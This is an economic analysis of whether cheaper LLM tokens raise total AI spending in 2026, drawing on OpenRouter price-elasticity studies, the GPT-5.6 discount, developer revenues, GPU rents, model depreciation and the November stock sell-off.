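Better models cost more and also attract more users, so simply comparing prices and usage across models makes buyers look less sensitive to price than they are. Demirer and colleagues avoided this problem by studying open-source models, which any company with enough GPUs can download and sell access to. Several companies host the same model on OpenRouter at different prices, and they change those prices often.

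The researchers estimated an elasticity of 0.55 when they compared all models and hosts together, and 1.08 when they compared only hosts of the same model. Their preferred estimate, 1.11, compares hosts of the same model on the same day and allows for lasting differences between hosts. Its standard error is 0.22, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.5. The paper also uses Microsoft Azure records, but this estimate uses only OpenRouter data because it requires several hosts competing to sell the same model.

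An elasticity of 1.11 would slightly favor the Jevons argument if it held for the whole market, but it describes a single host. Suppose one host cuts its price by 10% and sells 11% more tokens. If eight of those eleven percentage points come from customers of other hosts, only three are new demand, and a 10% cut by every host at once would raise total use by about 3%. Some of the switching may have happened without buyers deciding to switch, because OpenRouter's software can automatically send requests to cheaper hosts. Demirer and colleagues therefore expect the market-wide elasticity to be well below their estimate, and they see "limited scope for Jevons-Paradox effects" in the short run.

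The estimate doesn't settle how buyers respond in the long run, because it compares daily prices and a company may need months to decide what to do with cheaper tokens. It also leaves out closed models such as Claude and GPT, and therefore most of the spending. Closed models handled about three quarters of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025 and cost roughly eight to ten times as much as open models of similar measured ability.

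The same paper has some evidence that cheap models bring in new demand. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast and cheap but not among the most capable models, took little use from its rivals, and total use grew as its own use did. By contrast, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet at a price close to its predecessor's, use of the older version fell by nearly as much as use of the new one rose. Jevons would have expected the growth in total use after a cheap model's release, but a comparison of a few launches cannot rule out other causes.

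In *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, Lisk (2026) of New York University's Stern School of Business tried to include closed models. Sellers rarely change the price of an individual closed model, so Lisk grouped each company's models into flagship, balanced and value products, whose average prices do change. The resulting elasticity of 0.78 would mean that a product loses revenue when its price falls.

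That conclusion depends on Lisk's guess that the market was twice the usage seen on OpenRouter. If it was 1.5 times that usage, the elasticity becomes 1.10, which is above one. The method also assumes that the market grows in step with OpenRouter's usage each week, so it cannot show whether cheaper tokens made the market larger. The study is more informative about switching, which was about 15 times stronger within the open-source and closed groups than between them.

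### The GPT-5.6 discount

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI made price cuts far larger than those in these studies. On July 9 it launched three versions of its model GPT-5.6: Sol, the most capable; Terra, the mid-range version; and Luna, the cheap one. On July 27 Terra and Luna became available through OpenRouter at half price. On July 30 OpenAI cut its list prices by 20% for Terra and about 80% for Luna. The discounts combined, so until August 14 OpenRouter's customers could buy Terra for 60% less than at launch and Luna for 90% less.

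OpenAI attributed the list-price cuts to greater efficiency. Its *Advancing the price performance frontier with GPT-5.6* describes improvements to low-level chip code that helped cut the cost of serving the model by 20%. A 20% saving alone could not cover an 80% price cut, so OpenAI must have found other savings or accepted a thinner margin. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that cheaper Chinese models had increased the pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their prices.

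According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, daily use of Terra rose 5.6-fold and use of Luna 13.8-fold compared with the weeks before the discount. Some growth was likely anyway because the models were new, but use of Sol, which launched on the same day and stayed at full price, rose by only 11%. At the discounts in force for most of the period, spending would have risen about 2.2-fold on Terra and 1.4-fold on Luna.

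More spending on Terra and Luna may not mean more total spending on AI. If a customer moves a job from a model where it costs $10 to one where it costs $1, the cheaper model's sales rise by $1 and the industry's revenue falls by $9. Data centers depend on the industry's total revenue, so they become harder to pay for when a price cut mostly moves customers between sellers.

Terra and Luna rose from 0.7% to 7.8% of all tokens on OpenRouter, and about three quarters of that gain matched a loss of share by other companies. OpenRouter concluded that most of the gain came from OpenAI's rivals, but share data alone can't establish this. Shares always add up to 100%, so rivals would have lost share even if every additional token had been new demand, and most of them sold more tokens than before. Anthropic's volume fell, which is better evidence of switching. Some buyers may also have moved to OpenRouter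 from OpenAI's own API, where the half-price offer did not apply. Their tokens would count as growth on OpenRouter without being new to OpenAI.

Most of the customers the discount attracted did not stay. More than 100,000 used Terra or Luna during the discount. In the six days after it ended, 32% of them still used one of the two, and 18% used at least as much as before. Yet total daily use of Terra and Luna was 38% higher in those six days than during the discount, which means the accounts that stayed were much larger than the typical one. This supports the claim that low prices create lasting use, though six days is a short time and prices never returned to their starting level, with Luna still costing 80% less than at launch.

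### Spending in 2026

One discount is weak evidence about total spending. No public source covers the whole market, but Ramp, which issues payment cards to businesses, publishes figures on what its customers spend on AI. Tunguz (2026) reports in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* that these customers' token use rose 85-fold and their spending 29-fold between January 2025 and November 2026.

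Tunguz estimates an elasticity of 4.3 for a shorter period in the same data, when tokens rose 11.1-fold and spending rose 4.7-fold. The calculation appears to use a 43% fall in price, but dividing spending by tokens gives a 58% fall and an elasticity of 2.8. Both elasticities are far above one, but Ramp's data exclude direct contracts between large companies and AI developers, as well as purchases through cloud marketplaces, which bring in nearly half of Anthropic's revenue.

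OpenRouter published its own study of spending in November 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) gives the main results. Between the weeks of January 5 and November 16, paid token use on the marketplace rose 44-fold and spending 7.6-fold, while the average price paid fell by 83%, to 17% of its earlier level. If the fall in price had caused all of the growth in tokens, the elasticity would be

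ln 44 ÷ ln(1 ÷ 0.17) ≈ 3.78 ÷ 1.77 ≈ 2.1

Developers also released better models during those ten months, and new customers arrived who might have come even at the old prices. The same figures fit an elasticity of 1 if these other causes raised demand 7.6-fold, or 0.8 if they raised it about 11-fold. In the second case, the price cuts reduced spending, but the other causes increased it by more. The figure of 2.1 therefore describes how token use and prices changed together, and it cannot be used to predict the effect of another price cut.

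OpenRouter also calculated its measure for each quarter, and the measure fell steeply. The last column below shows the price cut that would double spending if each figure were a true elasticity. The bottom row is derived from the latest four weeks of data, in which token use was 39% higher than in the previous four weeks and spending did not grow.

| Period in 2026 | OpenRouter's elasticity measure | Price cut needed to double spending |
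|---|---|---|
| Second quarter | 5.5 | 14% |
| Third quarter | 1.6 | 69% |
| Fourth quarter, to November 16 | 1.2 | 97% |
| Latest four weeks | about 1.0 | no cut is large enough |

Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, took these data as a sign that the Jevons argument was failing, and wrote that the elasticity was falling "ever closer to zero". Spending stays flat when the elasticity is one, which is roughly where OpenRouter's measure stood in November. At zero, buyers would use no more tokens than before and an 83% price cut would cut revenue by 83%, but nothing in the data looks like that. Kedrosky's claim that spending growth slowed for most of 2026 is better supported, since Ramp's figures also show it.

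The quarterly decline doesn't prove that buyers have become less sensitive to price. If fewer new customers arrived in the autumn than in the spring, the measure would fall even if existing customers responded to prices as before. It would also fall if buyers moved existing work to cheaper models, because the average price would drop without any increase in tokens. The explanation matters less for revenue, because spending on the marketplace stopped growing whatever the cause.

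CFi.CN's *AI用量暴增支出却近乎停滞 效率悖论考验AI投资回报* (2026), a Chinese summary of the study, reports that large companies tended to keep the savings, while growing companies with products built around AI were more willing to expand their use. Dubach illustrates why a large company might do this with a bank that has approved $2 million for reviewing contracts with AI. If its supplier cuts token prices tenfold, the bank can review ten times as many contracts on the same budget, but its head of operations would have a hard time arguing for a larger one on the grounds that tokens had become cheaper. The bank's elasticity is then exactly one, or lower if it runs out of contracts to review. A startup that sells AI agents has more reason to buy extra tokens, since lower prices can bring it new customers.

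OpenRouter's customers are not typical of the market. Many are developers and young companies that can change models easily, whereas Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of the firms on Azure used only one model in a given month. The November study also leaves out subscriptions, purchases made directly from AI companies, free models, resellers and customers who bring their own access keys. A customer who outgrows the marketplace and signs a contract with Anthropic would appear in the study's data as lost spending.

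### Anthropic's revenue

Anthropic's own accounts include many of the sales that Ramp and OpenRouter miss. In 2026 the company filed an S-1, the document a US company submits before it offers shares to the public. Tunguz reports from it that revenue in the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, 13.6 times as much as a year earlier. Net revenue retention was 900%, meaning existing customers were spending about nine times as much as they had the year before, so the growth cannot have come only from people trying AI for the first time.

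Tunguz also sees evidence of a high elasticity in the launch of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, which lowered the cost of completing a task. Anthropic's sales growth then jumped from 48% a quarter to 132%. But Opus 4.5 was also a new model, and customers may have come for its capabilities rather than the lower cost. Anthropic may also have taken some of the new sales from competitors, which can't be determined from its accounts alone.

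The filing and the OpenRouter study are more consistent than they first appear. Anthropic's figures end in June, before spending on the marketplace slowed, and OpenRouter's measure was still 5.5 for that quarter. Anthropic's figures also start from a low base. Its first-half revenue was about $33 billion annualized, less than 7% of the $500 billion a year that the whole industry would need under Cahn's 2026 calculation if chips last six years.

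Buyers also spend most of their money on expensive models. Dubach cites figures from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures showing that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, account for 19% of the tokens enterprises use but only 4% of their spending. Per token, these companies pay less than a fifth as much for open-weight models as for the rest. At those prices, even a large rise in the use of cheap models would add little to revenue.

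Some developers have raised the prices of their best models. Tunguz notes in *There's not enough AI* that Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in July 2026 at $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus 5, and that the price of Google's leading Gemini model had risen from $1.50 to $12 over four generations. If customers keep paying such prices, revenue can grow without the price cuts that the Jevons argument relies on.

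## Paying for larger frontier models, autumn 2026

Frontier scaling means training successive leading models with ever more computing power. Developers pay for each training run before they can sell the new model, so the money has to come from sales of existing models or from investors. Even if falling token prices raise revenue, as they would under the Jevons argument, the extra revenue helps pay for training only if it exceeds the cost of serving the extra customers.

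### From token sales to training runs

A developer's training budget is roughly:

revenue − cost of serving customers − other costs + outside capital

Revenue minus the cost of serving customers is gross profit. Suppose a developer takes in $10 billion a year, spends half of it on serving customers, and then cuts its token prices tenfold. Its gross profit, which was $5 billion, now depends on the price elasticity of demand and on how much chip time the developer has saved per token:

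| Elasticity | Revenue | Gross profit if each token needs a tenth of the chip time | Gross profit if each token needs a fifth of the chip time | Chip-hours in the last case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | $6.3 billion | $3.2 billion | none | 1.3 times |
| 1 | $10 billion | $5 billion | none | 2 times |
| 1.3 | $20 billion | $10 billion | none | 4 times |

If the cost of serving a token falls by the same percentage as its price, a demand elasticity of 1.3 doubles the developer's gross profit, and it can pay for a larger training run from its own sales. At an elasticity of 1, gross profit stays at $5 billion, and the developer needs investors to fund a larger run. At 0.8, gross profit falls by almost $2 billion, and the developer may have to raise money just to repeat its last run.

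If the cost of producing a token falls only fivefold, it equals the token's price, and the developer earns no gross profit however elastic demand is. Demand could still keep four times as many chips busy, which would benefit the data center's owner but leave the developer renting those chips with nothing to spend on training. When chips are scarce, serving customers also takes up chip time that the developer could otherwise use for training.

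The latest spending data are closest to the middle row. OpenRouter's measure had fallen to about one by November, although it is not a true elasticity. The Chinese financial commentator 资本记事 (2026) reports in *杰文斯悖论失灵，AI降温面临重估* that spending by Ramp's customers barely grew between August and October, then rose 12% in the data to mid-November.

### Token prices and GPU rents

During 2026, GPU rents rose while token prices fell. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, concluded that the industry's costs exceeded what it could charge, and that the gap was growing. The two prices alone can't establish this, because each chip may have been producing more tokens per hour.

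According to figures from 资本记事, the rental price of Nvidia's B200 chip rose 48% between late August and late November, while the price of Anthropic's tokens fell from $1.46 to $0.75 per million. To keep the same percentage margin at those prices, Anthropic would have needed to produce 2.9 times as many tokens per chip-hour.

Better engineering alone is unlikely to have caused the whole fall in three months. $0.75 is far below the list prices of Anthropic's leading models, so it must be an average that includes much cheaper tokens. Part of the fall probably came from customers moving to smaller models, which also need less chip time. Tunguz believes AI developers are cutting the cost of a token faster than rents are rising, but he gives no figures. He plans to watch whether the developers' gross margins stay above 40% in 2027.

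Higher rents also make training more expensive. After a 48% increase, a fixed budget buys about a third fewer chip-hours. Developers with long contracts pay the higher rates only when they renew, and Tunguz notes that CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs, has been raising its prices by 30% to 50% at renewal.

Some GPU rents began to fall in November. 资本记事 describes a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that SpaceX, now one of the largest GPU landlords, had cut the rent for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from $15–15.50 per chip-hour to $10–12. Anthropic had decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200 chips, and SpaceX offered them for early 2027 at about $5 an hour each, below the latest market price of $6.53. Three months of training on the 50,000 chips would cost about $715 million at the market price and $550 million at SpaceX's.

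Some investors took SpaceX's price cuts as a sign that efficiency was growing faster than demand. Others pointed out that SpaceX had only stopped charging small customers more than it charged Anthropic and Google. Nebius, which also rents out GPUs, had raised its on-demand price for the B300 chip by 20% in October. One company's new prices are not enough to show whether efficiency is outpacing demand.

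Lower rents would make training cheaper but would hurt the companies that borrowed to buy the chips. Lenders now advance 50% of the value of such purchases, down from 80%, 资本记事 reports. A buyer of $10 billion of chips must therefore put up $5 billion of its own money instead of $2 billion. Developers may get cheap computing for a while but have less to rent later, because the companies that supply it are building less.

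### How quickly a model loses its market

Developers also have to earn back the cost of a model before customers leave it for a better one. In the December version of *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) measured how quickly customers leave. They followed paid models on OpenRouter week by week from February 2024 to October 2026, treating each release as a separate version with fixed capability. They counted a version as frontier if it ranked in the top tenth for capability when it was released.

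The median frontier version lost half of its share of marketplace revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period, and about 96% within a year. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, reached 18% of revenue but was below 1% a year after launch. Frontier versions' share of tokens fell fastest in programming, where it halved in nine weeks. Halving took 38 weeks in health, and translation showed no decline.

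A model version can lose share because it becomes less attractive or because its competitors improve. To separate the two, Zhang and Zhang assume that versions at least 26 weeks old keep the same appeal as long as their prices don't change. Any fall in those versions' combined share then measures how much the alternatives have gained, and the researchers can see which models gained it. They attribute 84% of the first-year decline in share to newer versions from rival developers, 14% to newer versions from the same developer, and almost none to price changes.

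The exact split is uncertain. If buyers prefer to stay with a developer they already use, that developer's new models account for 36% of the decline and rivals for 79%. The shares total more than 100% because other changes partly offset the decline. Counting only older versions that are at least a year old lowers the rivals' share to 53%.

When the market is growing, a version's revenue falls more slowly than its share. Total spending on the marketplace grew about twelvefold over the year in which the researchers followed a typical frontier version, so the version's revenue fell by only 8%. OpenAI's and Anthropic's total revenue grew more slowly. Had spending on the marketplace grown at those rates, the version would have lost 67% to 78% of its revenue. If the market stops growing, as spending on OpenRouter did in November, revenue falls as fast as share.

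Zhang and Zhang use these results to calculate how much a model version must earn to cover its training cost. The table applies their method to a training run costing $1 billion. Starting revenue is annualized revenue about a month after launch, and the last column repeats the calculation with a lower gross margin.

| Yearly growth of the market | Lifetime revenue, in years of starting revenue | Starting revenue needed at a 60% margin | Starting revenue needed at a 30% margin |
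|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | $4.2 billion | $8.3 billion |
| 2.7-fold | 0.53 | $3.1 billion | $6.3 billion |
| 4.5-fold | 0.65 | $2.6 billion | $5.1 billion |
| About 12-fold | 1.20 | $1.4 billion | $2.8 billion |

These targets are demanding, but a developer doesn't have to recover all its spending from one version, because it reuses data, methods and sometimes a whole base model in later releases. The researchers estimate that a developer's lead in capability shrinks by 39% to 50% a year, much more slowly than a single version loses its share. Companies with long contracts probably also leave more slowly than OpenRouter's customers.

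Even so, developers have to train new models to keep customers as well as to win them. By the researchers' formula, a leading developer that stopped releasing models would lose about 87% of its share in a year. If every developer of closed models stopped, each would still lose about 41%, because customers would move to improving open-weight models. A developer with flat revenue therefore can't safely save money by skipping a generation.

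In the first version of the paper, from January 2026, Zhang and Zhang argued that when tokens get cheaper, companies redesign their agents to reason longer, remember more and use more tools. They called the result a "structural Jevons paradox", in which lower prices raise both the use of computing and the industry's revenue. A simulation supported this, but it included only mechanisms the theory already assumed.

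The main text of the December version no longer makes that claim. An appendix still proves that a developer of AI applications will choose a more complex design as tokens get cheaper relative to what it sells. The proof supports the mechanism but does not show that the effect is strong enough to raise total spending. Dubach had cited the January theory as a counterargument to his own view that cheaper tokens won't pay for data centers, and the revision weakens that counterargument.

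### OpenAI's revenue and losses

OpenAI shows that a developer can run into trouble while demand for AI is still growing. Its revenue grew 50% between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). But at the end of November its annualized revenue was about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below its own target. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) takes the November figures from The Wall Street Journal, which partly blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2.

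This fits the depreciation study better than it fits an explanation based on price alone. A developer that releases a disappointing model loses market share to its rivals, however elastic total demand is. OpenAI says that it is still growing rapidly, that annualized revenue from business customers doubled in the third quarter, and that its advertising sales are rising fast.

Landymore puts OpenAI's third-quarter operating loss at $13.5 billion. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026) gives an adjusted loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of about $10 billion. On either figure, OpenAI spent more than two dollars for every dollar it took in, so investors were paying for any increase in training.

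Investors were still willing to fund frontier models, but they were choosing between developers. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year, and a person familiar with its finances told Forlini that it had $130 billion on its balance sheet. That would last almost three years at the same rate. It has struggled to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering the valuation it was asking for. Anthropic raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public in November.

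OpenAI and Anthropic depend on customers paying extra for leading models, and so far many do. According to Menlo Ventures figures that Dubach cites, frontier developers receive 69% of enterprise spending, compared with 4% for open-weight models. If cheap models become good enough for more enterprise work, token use could keep rising while the revenue that supports training shrinks. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, told Phillips that the companies using AI most were also slowing their spending the most, and that a fairly cheap model could do much of their work.

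### The November sell-off

Falling share prices make it harder to raise outside capital. On November 5, 2026, the S&P 500 fell 4.4%, its largest one-day drop since April 2025. Nvidia fell 9.3% and its competitor AMD fell 17.3% (Stanciuc, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026). The S&P 500 was at one point more than 11% below its record high but recovered to about 6% below it (AP, *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks*, 2026). It lost about 2.6% over the month (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound*, 2026).

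Published figures for the fall in Nvidia's shares differ mainly because they end on different days. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Selloff Deepens as CEO Exit Raises Questions Over AI Spending* (2026) reports a loss of over 29% from the end of October to November 20, while CFi.CN's *AI可持续疑虑重创科技股 11月成18年最差* (2026) gives 24.5% for all of November. Nvidia's business was still growing, with revenue for the latest quarter 103% higher than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Shares Lose 26% Through Nov. 28 as Market Reassesses Valuation* (2026).

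One longstanding cause, according to AP, was fear that AI would not earn enough to justify the investment, but investors also had newer worries. Voters across the country had just backed local ballot measures limiting data centers. Democrats had won the midterm elections, which made tougher regulation more likely. Interest rates were high and most investors expected them to rise, making data centers more expensive to finance.

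Nvidia's directors were investigating reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted its chief executive, Jensen Huang. According to another report, at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia hardware had gone to Chinese companies since 2023, which raised questions about US export controls. Ehsan (2026), in *Nvidia Just Had Its Worst 5 Days Since 2022*, considered the fall in Nvidia's shares specific to the company because AMD had gained over the same days. That is hard to reconcile with AMD's 17.3% fall on November 5. Orton (2026), in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*, reports that Huang resigned in mid-November and that the board reinstated him on November 23. The inquiry into export controls continued.

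The November falls had too many causes to show that investors had rejected the Jevons argument. The market's reaction on December 4 is slightly better evidence. After the report on OpenAI's revenue, CoreWeave fell 12% and Nvidia 8%, while Anthropic's shares hardly moved. Nvidia's fall also came a day after Huang appeared before a Senate committee, but that hearing is less likely than the revenue report to explain why CoreWeave fell further than Nvidia.

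### Money, power and chips

Frontier scaling could continue even if token revenue is weak. OpenAI and other leading developers are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. An investor who expects AGI to be worth trillions of dollars may accept years of losses, whatever the elasticity of demand for today's tokens. The hyperscalers can also fund AI with profits from advertising, shopping and ordinary cloud services. Scaling therefore depends less on token sales and more on how long investors and shareholders remain patient.

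A flat training budget can also buy better models each year. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the computing needed to train a language model to a given level had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, reaching the same level would cost one-eighth as much after two years, even if chips got no cheaper. But rivals benefit from many of the same improvements, so a developer that keeps its budget flat while others increase theirs could improve its model and still lose customers.

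In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 a training run could physically use about 10,000 times as much computing as GPT-4's, with power and chip manufacturing as the tightest limits. It left open whether developers would be willing to spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required. That question is more pressing now that Epoch AI has found hyperscalers' capex overtaking their operating cash flow.

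GPU rents and credit give some indication of whether money or the supply of chips and power limits developers more. Rents should rise when developers have money but can't get enough chips or power, as was the case for most of 2026, when even Microsoft was waiting for data-center capacity. If money is the tighter limit, rents should fall and loans should become harder to get, and both began to happen in November. Money may therefore limit companies that rely on lenders, such as the smaller GPU landlords, while richer companies are still waiting for power and buildings.

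Developers can also slow down for other reasons. At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was delaying the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security, AP reported. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day.
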